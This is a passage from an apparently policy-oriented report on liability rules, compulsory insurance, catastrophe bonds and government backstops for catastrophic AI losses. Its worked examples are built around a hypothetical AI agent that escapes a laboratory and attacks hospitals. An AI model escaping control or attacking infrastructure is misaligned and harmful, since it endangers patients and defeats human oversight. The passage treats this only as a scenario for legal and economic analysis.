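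These rules would help the German families a good deal, but they leave out much of the loss in a catastrophe. Only natural persons can recover, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. The hospitals could not claim under the directive for their networks, records or lost income. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money lost by an AI agent either.

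The developer can also avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for models that their developers do not fully understand. Member states may, however, remove it for specific types of product.

The directive also excludes a model that nobody has supplied or used commercially in the EU. If an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory in California and attacked a hospital in Berlin, the patients might have no claim under the directive. The directive is not restricted to EU residents, so a Kenyan visitor who died in that hospital could be covered if the model was on the EU market. But the EU's conflict-of-laws rules would normally apply Kenyan law to the widow's claim, because the death occurred in Nairobi.

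A second directive, on AI liability, would have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It covered fault-based claims, including those by companies such as hospitals. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a breach of duty had caused the harm.

In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also links the renewed debate to incidents that happened before commercial release. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework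 for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reports.

### China

China has no statute specifically on AI liability. Under its Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, most tort claims require fault, but producers are strictly liable for defective products. They can also owe punitive damages if they knowingly sold a defective product that killed or seriously injured someone. These product rules may not help victims of AI much, because the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and required proof of fault in a dispute over a chatbot's false information about a university.

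The code does not exclude foreign victims. In a product case, Chinese conflict-of-laws rules would let the widow choose the law of the producer's main place of business. She may therefore have a claim against a Chinese developer, but nobody is known to have brought such a claim after a large AI accident. The Chinese government controls developers mainly through registration and content rules, which regulators enforce.

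### When a developer cannot pay

Even if victims overcome these obstacles and a court awards them full compensation, the developer may have had too little reason to be careful, because it cannot lose more than it has. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it would owe more in damages than it could pay.

Suppose a precaution costs $80 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $30 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of $150 million of harm a year, so a developer that omitted it would be negligent under the *Carroll Towing* formula. But a developer with only $10 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves it an average of only $50 million a year. If the developer cares only about money, it will decline the precaution, even if it is certain that it would lose in court.

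A developer with more than $16 billion in assets takes the precaution without any insurance, because half a percent of its assets is more than $80 million.

Insurance can change the poorer developer's decision. Suppose it has to hold $10 billion of cover on top of its own assets, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay in claims. The premium is $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The precaution now saves the developer $50 million in premiums and $50 million in its own expected losses, which together exceed the $80 million cost. Any cover above $6 billion would be enough, since the cover and the developer's assets would then total more than $16 billion.

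This works only if the insurer sees the precaution and lowers the premium. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the developer saves only $50 million and again declines to take the precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would see enough of what developers do, because cyber insurers rely on questionnaires and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry.

The developer would not choose to buy this policy. Without insurance or the precaution, it expects to lose $100 million a year. With both, it pays $80 million for the precaution and $50 million for the premium, and still expects to lose $50 million of its own money, for a total of $180 million. The policy mainly benefits victims whom the developer would otherwise have left unpaid. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, therefore argues that insurance would have to be compulsory to correct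 the problem, while noting that the law could instead require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the question.)

Trout finds strong evidence of judgment-proofness in studies of environmental damage. One, by the economist Judson Boomhower, examined what happened after Texas required oil and gas producers to post bonds against environmental costs. About 6% of producers left the market, mainly small firms that tended to have poor environmental records, and environmental outcomes improved.

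However, the risk of bankruptcy also makes precautions slightly cheaper for a firm, because a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. In this example, the developer would have lost the $80 million in only one year out of 200, so the discount is a trivial $400,000 or so a year.

### What developers could pay now

In mid-2025 Trout asked whether a $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of the main developers. Bankruptcy seemed extremely unlikely for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but very plausible for the start-ups. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might have been able to raise more money.

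The figures for the start-ups are badly out of date. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1. The amount on hand is about eight times the $16 billion tipping point. OpenAI raised more than $100 billion in early 2026, partly in instalments, though it has been spending heavily. Alphabet reported more than $90 billion in cash and marketable securities in late 2025.

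Judgment-proofness therefore gives these companies little reason to skip a precaution against a $30 billion loss. It still matters for smaller developers. Mistral's annualised revenue was about $30 million in Trout's figures. It has raised much more money since, but a $30 billion award would almost certainly bankrupt it. DeepSeek does not publish accounts.

A developer's cash understates what its owners would lose in bankruptcy, because they would also lose its future business, which investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars for the leading companies. Managers may therefore fear a ruinous award more than they would if only cash were at stake. But victims cannot collect a valuation that has collapsed, and they would have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power come to roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Suppose a disaster drove away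 its customers and left it with $60 billion, against $30 billion of claims from victims and $100 billion from suppliers. If all the claims ranked equally, the victims would receive about $14 billion, or 46 cents on the dollar.

Larger disasters make even the richest developers judgment-proof. A 0.03% annual chance of a $1 trillion loss has the same expected cost as a 1% chance of a $30 billion loss, so halving the chance of the $1 trillion loss also prevents an average of $150 million of harm a year. But a developer with $131 billion to lose would save only about $20 million a year, so it would decline to spend $80 million on that reduction.

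For a $30 billion loss, a rich developer's incentives depend more on how likely victims are to win and collect. In the earlier calculation for the hospital attack, victims could expect to recover a tenth of their losses, given the risks of litigation. At that rate, the $80 million precaution would save the developer only $15 million a year, however rich it was. The precaution would be worthwhile only if the developer expected to pay for more than 53% of the harm.

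### Punitive damages for uninsurable disasters

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, wants to make legal claims easier to win and to deter disasters too large for anyone to pay for. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses, and broader use of punitive damages for catastrophic risks that insurers cannot cover. American courts sometimes award punitive damages on top of compensation. Under this proposal, they would make a developer that caused a smaller accident pay for the much larger disaster it had risked.

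A simple way to write the punitive award is:

*D* = *e* × *q* × *U* ÷ *p*

- *D* is the punitive award after the smaller accident.
- *p* is the annual chance of that accident.
- *q* is the annual chance of the uninsurable disaster.
- *U* is the loss from the disaster in money, so *q* × *U* is its expected annual cost.
- *e* is an elasticity: the percentage by which the chance of the disaster falls when precautions cut the chance of the smaller accident by 1%.

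Dividing by *p* is necessary because the developer pays only in years when the smaller accident happens. The elasticity keeps the award low when the smaller accident and the disaster have little in common. Without it, developers would have a strong reason to adopt measures that prevented small accidents but did nothing about the disaster.

Suppose the hospital attack had a 1% annual chance, and the same flaw had a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the larger loss is $100 trillion and its expected cost is $1 billion a year. If *e* is 0.5, the punitive award is $50 billion, on top of $3 billion in compensation. A precaution that made the hospital attack 10% less likely would then save the developer $50 million a year in expected punitive damages. It would also make the larger disaster 5% less likely, reducing that disaster's expected cost by the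 same $50 million a year, so the punitive award gives the developer the right incentive.

The best objection is that nobody knows *q*. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by much more than a factor of ten, and an error of that size would turn the $50 billion award into $5 billion or $500 billion. A developer cannot respond sensibly to a penalty that depends so much on which expert the jury believes.

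American law is also a serious obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop in these cases. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example is about 17 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit, which would include all 10 million potential victims here. California also bars insurers from paying punitive damages. Unless its legislature changed that, compulsory insurance would not cover the largest part of the award, and a developer with $10 billion could ignore most of it.

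### One liable developer and a cap

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a more limited rule for disasters that insurers could cover. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute could define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as critical infrastructure. Victims could claim only from the developer, up to a cap, and the developer would have to hold insurance. Trout borrows the idea of channelling all liability to one party from nuclear power.

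Under channelling, the widow would not have to work out whether the developer, the reseller or the customer was at fault. Insurers would know that one accident could not trigger claims on all three companies' policies. According to research Trout cites, developers can usually prevent accidents at lower cost than their customers can, and this advantage grows as models become more autonomous.

The cap is meant to make insurance affordable. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can lose, and Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay by itself, so the cap should not weaken the incentive to take care. On Trout's account, a cap much above $200 billion would probably lead developers to scale back their activity rather than take more care.

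Anthropic's finances make the cap harder to set than it was in 2024. The cap has to be well above what the company could pay, which now means well above $131 billion. But Trout later put the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. For the richest developers, no cap can be both well above what they could pay and low enough to insure, so the proposal now suits smaller developers better.

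Compulsory insurance would still correct for overconfidence at a rich developer. The companies that push ahead fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. If managers put the chance of the $30 billion disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, they will think the $80 million precaution saves only $15 million, however much money the company has. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would charge the company for the risk every year.

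The main objection to exclusive liability is that it removes liability from everyone else who might have prevented the accident. A customer that gave an agent its administrator passwords and ignored every alarm would owe the victims nothing. The developer could try to control such customers through its contracts, but not if they ran a copy of an open model. An American statute also would not bind a Kenyan court, so a victim's widow could still sue the customer in Nairobi under Kenyan law. Insurers would not get the certainty the rule was supposed to give them unless other countries adopted it too.

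### Making rivals pay the remainder

Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed shared residual liability in 2025. Under this scheme, if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. OPOL's members give a similar guarantee for oil spills, but only up to a fixed limit.

In the example, the developer with $10 billion leaves its rivals to pay $20 billion. Its precaution would save them $100 million a year on average, which is more than the $80 million it costs. The rivals would have good reason to insist on the precaution or even pay for it, and they are better placed than most insurers to judge whether it works. But if five rivals shared the burden equally, each would save only $20 million a year, and none would pay for the precaution alone. They would need to set standards together and inspect one another, and competition law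 could make that cooperation risky.

Careful developers may reasonably object to paying for careless ones they cannot control. A new company with few assets could take large risks mostly at its rivals' expense, and a big enough loss could bankrupt some of those rivals too. The problem is worse across borders, because American developers could hardly inspect DeepSeek's laboratories, and an American statute could not easily make DeepSeek pay for an accident at OpenAI. The scheme would probably need a licensing rule to keep reckless companies out. Existing members would then want a say in who got a licence, which they could use to exclude competitors.

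### Whether strict liability can hurt potential victims

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that holding companies strictly liable for the AI they sell could leave potential victims worse off. Many of them already have insurance against injury, he argues, and would pay for a second layer through higher prices. He accepts that victims will often struggle to prove why an AI system failed, which leads many scholars to favor strict liability.

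Suppose AI products cause $10 of medical bills per customer a year, all covered by the customers' health insurance. If strict liability then makes developers pay for these injuries, the developers take more care and prevent a fifth of them. That leaves $8 of bills, but lawyers and claims handling double the cost, so prices rise by $16. Customers get $8 back, either as damages or as lower health premiums if their insurers reclaim the money. Their premiums also fall by $2 because there are fewer injuries. They end up $6 a year worse off, unless avoiding the injuries is worth more than that to them.

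Geistfeld's warning is strongest for frequent, modest injuries to customers who have good health insurance. It is much weaker for the hospital attack. The widow did not buy the product, so she pays none of the higher price, and she may have no policy that pays for her husband's death. Existing insurance may not pay for much of the attack either, since Trout considers it almost certain that current policies exclude failures of critical infrastructure. The warning is therefore a better reason to limit strict liability to catastrophes than to reject it.

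## Whether catastrophic AI losses can be insured

Trout and Weil both recommend a law requiring AI developers to hold insurance, but this can work only if someone is willing to sell it. Insurers now offer policies for modest AI losses. A developer that wanted $3 billion of cover against something like the hospital attack probably would not find it, although shipowners and airlines buy cover on roughly that scale.

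### How insurers divide a large risk

An insurer rarely takes on a very large risk alone. If a developer wants protection against claims of up to $1 billion, for example, a broker splits the risk into layers and finds insurers for each.

- The developer pays the first $25 million itself, which is its retention.
- A primary policy pays the next $75 million, and the insurer that wrote it usually runs the legal defence.
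- A lower group of excess policies pays the next $400 million.
- An upper group of excess policies pays the last $500 million.

If claims come to $300 million, the developer pays $25 million, the primary policy pays $75 million and the lower excess policies pay $200 million. After the $3 billion attack, the policies together would pay $975 million, and the developer would owe the remaining $2.025 billion.

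Several insurers usually share a layer. Ten insurers might each take $50 million of the upper layer and pass $35 million of that to reinsurers. The same few reinsurers often cover many insurers, so a long list of insurers overstates how many separate companies would bear the loss. A catastrophe bond passes part of the loss to investors, which brings in money from outside the insurance industry.

A dollar of cover costs less in the higher layers because losses reach them less often. However, insurers charge more there relative to the claims they expect, since they have little data on rare losses and must hold capital against them. AI catastrophes would mostly fall in the top layers, where this markup is highest.

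### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, in a roughly predictable pattern | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
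| Maximum possible loss | Insurers could pay for the worst case | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | One incident can bring large damages or fines |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | There is little data so far |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check a customer's systems and controls |
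| Adequate premiums | Premiums cover the costs and customers can afford them | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | Policies pay enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is reasonably settled | Rules on copyright, liability and AI are still changing |

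The worst problems are maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry, according to Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a summary of the same research. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) counts these three as outright failures, five other criteria as partial problems and one as satisfied. (Its opening pages put loss frequency among the failures in place of average loss, but the Geneva Association expects losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term.)

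The Geneva Association concedes that its scoring is subjective. It also assessed ordinary businesses that use generative AI, not the companies that train the most capable models. The finding on average loss seems the weakest of the three. CSIS supports it with outcomes ranging from the C$812 that Air Canada paid after its chatbot misinformed a customer to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But those are different kinds of loss, and an insurer would price them separately, as it does theft and fire.

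Maximum possible loss matters most in determining whether a catastrophe can be insured. Information asymmetry is also worse with frontier models, because a developer may restrict access to a dangerous model so tightly that underwriters cannot examine it. Insurers could reduce that problem by demanding inspections. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, also raise the public policy concern that insurance could inadvertently enable reckless uses of AI.

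A risk can fail some of the criteria for insurability and still be insured. Insurers cover hurricanes, whose worst-case losses are enormous, and they cover terrorism with government help. They manage these risks by limiting what each policy pays and tracking how many of their policies a single event could affect.

### Why shared models matter

Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect about ten a year, and it will see 20 or more only about once in 300 years. If every business instead depends on the same AI model, and a fault in that model hits all of them, the average is still ten claims a year. But the insurer then has a 60% chance of seeing no claims for 50 years, so it could charge far too little and still appear well run for decades before a fault produces 1,000 claims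 at once.

Most cases lie somewhere between these two. If *n* is the number of policies, *p* is the chance of a claim on each, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two policies, the variance of the number of claims is:

*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*]

Even a small correlation matters because it is multiplied by the number of policies. In this example, the standard deviation is about 3 claims when *ρ* is zero, 10 when it is 0.01, 32 when it is 0.1 and 99 when it is 1. Selling more policies makes an insurer's results steadier only if the policies are close to independent.

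Correlation between claims also raises premiums. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. If claims are independent, that loss is about $19 million, or $9 million more than the insurer expects to pay in an average year. If every claim depends on the same model, it is the full $1 billion. If investors want an 8% annual return on the capital held beyond expected claims, the insurer has to charge about $10,700 per policy in the first case and about $89,000 in the second. Many customers would refuse to pay eight times as much for the same average claims.

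*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of business deployments of these models. Dividing the 1,000 policies equally among three models helps only a little. If each model has its own 1% annual chance of a fault, about 333 claims will arrive together roughly every 34 years.

Losses at real businesses are not perfectly correlated, because businesses use different versions of a model and add their own safeguards. A fault that disables one hospital might be harmless in another. Nobody yet knows how much these differences reduce the risk of simultaneous losses. Conventional software can still fail widely, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CSIS cites that outage as a model for AI failures, but also argues that cyber losses, unlike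 AI losses, are limited by each organisation's own systems. The outage suggests that this difference is one of degree, since a single update disrupted many organisations at once.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance does not solve this, because it moves losses to other insurers. If every insurer has customers who rely on the same model, all of those losses build up at the reinsurers. In the hospital attack, one reinsurer could have to pay on both the developer's liability policy and the hospitals' own policies.

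### Exclusions

Most insurance for AI losses today comes from policies that do not mention AI, known as silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that silent cover made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and customers cannot be sure they are covered until a court rules. For example, a cyber policy might cover the acts of a "user" without making clear whether that includes an AI agent acting on its own.

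Insurers have begun to explicitly exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, form CG 40 47, applies to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover injuries to other people. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons 2026) explains that the form removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose its cover because a plaintiff alleged that AI was used, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

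CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Probably fewer insurers exclude AI than have permission to. AIG, for instance, obtained approval but said it had no current plans to use it. The Insurance Services Office has been drafting exclusions for AI agents since at least July.

The exclusions could hurt victims as well as policyholders. Suppose the agent that attacked the Nairobi hospital belonged to a small company in Ohio. The company's general liability policy might have paid the widow, but it probably would not with form CG 40 47 attached, and the company may have little other money to pay her.

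### What AI policies cover

A few specialists now sell insurance that names AI as a covered risk. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured guarantees about how well a model performs since 2018. These policies are useful to a business whose chatbot gives bad advice, but a $50 million payout would cover less than 2% of a $3 billion loss.

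*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products: 14 policies or extensions that advertise AI cover, six older kinds of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, mostly from insurers' public materials. They found a claim of cover in 243 combinations (17%), silent cover in 127 (9%) and an exclusion in 91 (6%). For the remaining 969, either they found no public position or the threat was irrelevant to the product.

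Insurers claimed to cover 53% of the combinations on which they had taken a position. That figure makes the market look healthier than it is. The researchers counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, without seeing the contract, and they acknowledge that they would have found much less cover with stricter coding. Many of the threats also overlap, and the count doesn't reflect payout limits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's policy is advertised as covering 44 threats, more than any other, but it pays at most $50 million.

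An earlier Aon table is much bleaker. By CSIS's count, it marks 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type as excluded unless the customer arranges special cover. The two studies differ mainly in scope, since Aon's table deals with standard business policies and omits the new specialist ones.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers: those that insurers openly cover, those left to silent cover, those they exclude, and those outside ordinary private insurance. Of the 55 rows in their table, the most important for catastrophic risk is the failure of a model on which many businesses depend, which falls in the last tier. No product they examined covers the combined losses from such a failure across many insurers' customers.

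### Developers' own cover

In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. Aon's Kalinich has said the industry does not yet have enough capacity for model providers.

These sums are small compared with those in other industries. The figures for those industries are approximate, and some large energy and manufacturing companies may hold more insurance than they disclose.

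| Insured risk | Cover available |
|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI, emerging AI risks (reported in 2025) | Up to $300 million |
| American nuclear power site, private liability cover | $500 million |
| Large airline, liability | $2 billion or more |
| Large ship, liabilities other than oil pollution | About $3 billion |
| World Trade Center, property damage (2001) | $3.55 billion |

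A $3 billion loss is therefore within what insurers have covered elsewhere. Trout estimates that the market could provide about $20 billion for one company, but this is well above anything in the table and is best read as an upper bound. If a single event hits many policyholders, Trout and colleagues expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. They consider much larger disasters practically uninsurable without governments.

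The World Trade Center policies also show that a payout can depend heavily on how an event is defined. The leaseholder argued that the two aircraft were two events, so it was owed $3.55 billion twice. Juries accepted this argument for only some of the insurers, and the insurers eventually paid about $4.55 billion in total. If a faulty model harmed 400 hospitals over three weeks, insurers and policyholders would probably also dispute how many events had occurred.

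In the filing it published in October 2026 before selling shares, Anthropic warned that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies write such warnings broadly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so this is not an estimate of what insurers could pay, but Anthropic has told investors that they may bear the loss themselves.

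OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, insurers they would own. A captive can set money aside and give a developer access to reinsurers. Unless the captive buys reinsurance, though, the loss stays with the developer's owners. The developer then keeps its reason to take care, but the captive adds only the money it has set aside to what victims can collect.

The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to grow as it did for cyber risks. They may well be right about everyday losses. But the cyber market took around 20 years to mature, and its growth is weak evidence about whether insurers would cover a $30 billion loss from one model.

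### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could raise more cover from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that cover hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly return. If a defined AI disaster occurs, the company uses some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose the amount used.

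Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money each year and would want four to six times that amount on top, because the risk is new and hard to measure. A developer would then pay 10–14% of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350–500 million of cover. Reti and Weil envisage this cover growing to $3–5 billion within years, helped by regulation and investors' growing confidence.

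At those rates, $3 billion of cover would cost $300–420 million a year, against an expected payout of $60 million. A company with Anthropic's $131 billion could bear the risk itself for less, so it would probably buy the bond only if a law required it. Investors also have reason to be cautious, because an AI disaster would probably bring down AI share prices, and they could lose on the bond and their other investments at once.

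To encourage care, Reti and Weil would tie each developer's payments to an independent safety rating. The incentive would be weak at first. If a better rating cut the rate from 14% to 10% on $100 million of cover, the developer would save $4 million a year. With the same rate cut, the developer would need $2 billion of cover for the saving to match the $80 million cost of the precaution in the earlier example.

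The event that triggers an insurance payment also affects how careful developers are. Paying only after a court award against a developer ties the payment to that developer's liability, but victims might wait years. Paying after a measurable technical event would be faster, though the event may be a poor sign of actual harm. Policies could instead pay once AI losses across the industry pass a set total. This avoids arguments about which developer was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over all developers.

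### Government backstops

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and some construction projects stalled. In 2002 Congress created a government backstop for terrorism losses and required insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After a large attack that the government certifies as terrorism, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the relevant lines. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for the whole programme.

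If a similar programme covered AI, an insurer with $1 billion in relevant premiums and $1.2 billion in claims would pay a $200 million deductible and $200 million of the remaining $1 billion. The government would pay the other $800 million. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance. The Treasury later recovers some or all of its money through surcharges on commercial policies (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026).

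This design would do little to encourage care. A bakery that had never used AI would still pay the surcharge, and a reckless developer would pay no more than a careful one. The insurer in the example bears only a third of the loss, so it has less reason to check its customers. The problem is worse for AI than for terrorism because a developer has far more influence over its models than a building's owner has over terrorists.

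The American nuclear scheme keeps more of the cost within the industry. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. CSIS prefers this model and describes an AI version from Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses beyond that. If ten developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $2 billion for a rival's accident, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

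AI would be harder to fit into such a scheme than nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas a model's failures could appear in thousands of businesses. The law would also have to define a covered disaster precisely. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and settled only in January 2024.

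Carpenter and colleagues would start by adapting a cheaper part of the US terrorism insurance programme. Every year the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires most insurers to estimate what they would pay. The 2026 scenario combines a plane crash on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. A similar exercise for AI would help insurers estimate their maximum loss, but not the likelihood of the disaster, which they also need to set a premium.

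### A state insurer with risk-based fees

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. By contrast, operators of American nuclear plants once paid the government fees based only on each plant's maximum power output, so the fees gave them no reason to run a plant more safely.

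The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including developers' own staff, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. If respondents predict that 20% of experts will put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 30% do, those 30% earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so honesty is the best strategy as long as most other respondents are honest. A developer would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee.

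Of these proposals, an annual fee equal to the full expected loss gives developers the strongest reason to guard against the largest disasters. In the earlier example of a 0.03% annual chance of a $1 trillion loss, even a developer with $131 billion would decline an $80 million precaution that halved the chance. That is the result without the fee. With it, the developer would take the precaution, because doing so would cut the fee from $300 million to $150 million. The fee works even for a disaster that would leave nobody to sue, because the developer pays beforehand.

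Trout would spend the fees on safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would add $12 million to bring the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. Developers could abuse this by agreeing to back one another's projects, so the scheme would need penalties for collusion.

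The main weakness is that experts can answer the survey honestly and still be wrong. If they overestimated the risk tenfold, the $300 million fee would become $3 billion and might stop useful work. If they underestimated it tenfold, the precaution would save the developer only $15 million, and the developer would skip it. A precaution would also lower the fee only if the experts knew about it and believed it worked. An American programme would also have to decide whether to compensate people like the widow, who live abroad and do not vote in American elections.

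### China's state-directed cover

China is using insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. On 2 March 2026 four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority sectors. The guidelines call for specialised products and a national system of risk reserves, starting with pilot zones around Beijing, Shanghai and the southern cities near Hong Kong. CSIS reports that premiums for technology insurance grew by about 44% in 2025, compared with 7.4% for the whole insurance industry.

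Growth in premiums does not show that China can insure an AI catastrophe. The state-controlled insurer PICC is testing a policy for generative AI, but it covers claims that AI content infringed someone's copyright or portrait rights or harmed their reputation. It would not cover deaths caused by AI in a hospital. The state could add capacity by ordering its insurers to accept larger risks and backing them with public money if necessary.

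How the insurance affects developers' care would depend on the premiums. If state insurers charged every developer the same low premium to encourage adoption, careless developers would gain most. The government could instead make cheap cover conditional on safety tests, which it has more power to do than a private insurer competing for customers. The guidelines, as CSIS describes them, focus on adoption.

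## Whether insurers make the firms they insure safer

Private insurers can also make cover conditional on safety measures. Scholars disagree about how much this improves safety, because insurance weakens a firm's reason to take care. The insurer has to offset that effect before it can make the firm safer than it would be without insurance.

The precaution from the earlier example costs $80 million a year and halves a 1% annual chance of a $30 billion loss. A developer with $40 billion in assets and no insurance would pay for it, because it saves the developer an average of $150 million a year. If the developer then bought $20 billion of cover at a fixed premium, it would bear only $10 billion of the loss. The precaution would then save it an average of only $50 million a year, so a developer that cared only about money would drop it.

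The insurer could prevent this by inspecting the developer and charging $100 million a year if it takes the precaution and $200 million if it doesn't, which would bring the developer's total saving back to $150 million. Or the insurer could sell less than $14 billion of cover, leaving the developer with more than $16 billion at stake and enough reason to keep the precaution. Either way, the developer would be only as careful as it was before it bought insurance.

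### Private regulation or damage control

In *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), the American law professors Kyle Logue and Omri Ben-Shahar argued that insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. An insurer loses money when it misses a hazard, while a government agency does not. Once a customer has paid its premium, the insurer keeps whatever it saves by preventing claims. Safer customers also let it cut prices and win business.

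A summary for the Cato Institute describes how insurers make their customers safer. Insurers question applicants, visit sites, and can refuse to pay a customer who lied. Pollution insurers send engineers to examine landfills. Car insurers often give a 20% discount to owners who fit Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also protects other people's cars. An owner has little reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many of those cars has a reason to. For similar reasons, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

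The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of this only repairs harm that insurance itself does to customers' incentives. They say this is usually true of discounts for precautions, as in the example above. They do not count deductibles as a tool for reducing risk, since a deductible is a part of the loss that the customer has not insured. Trout answers that small deductibles can change behaviour by more than their size suggests.

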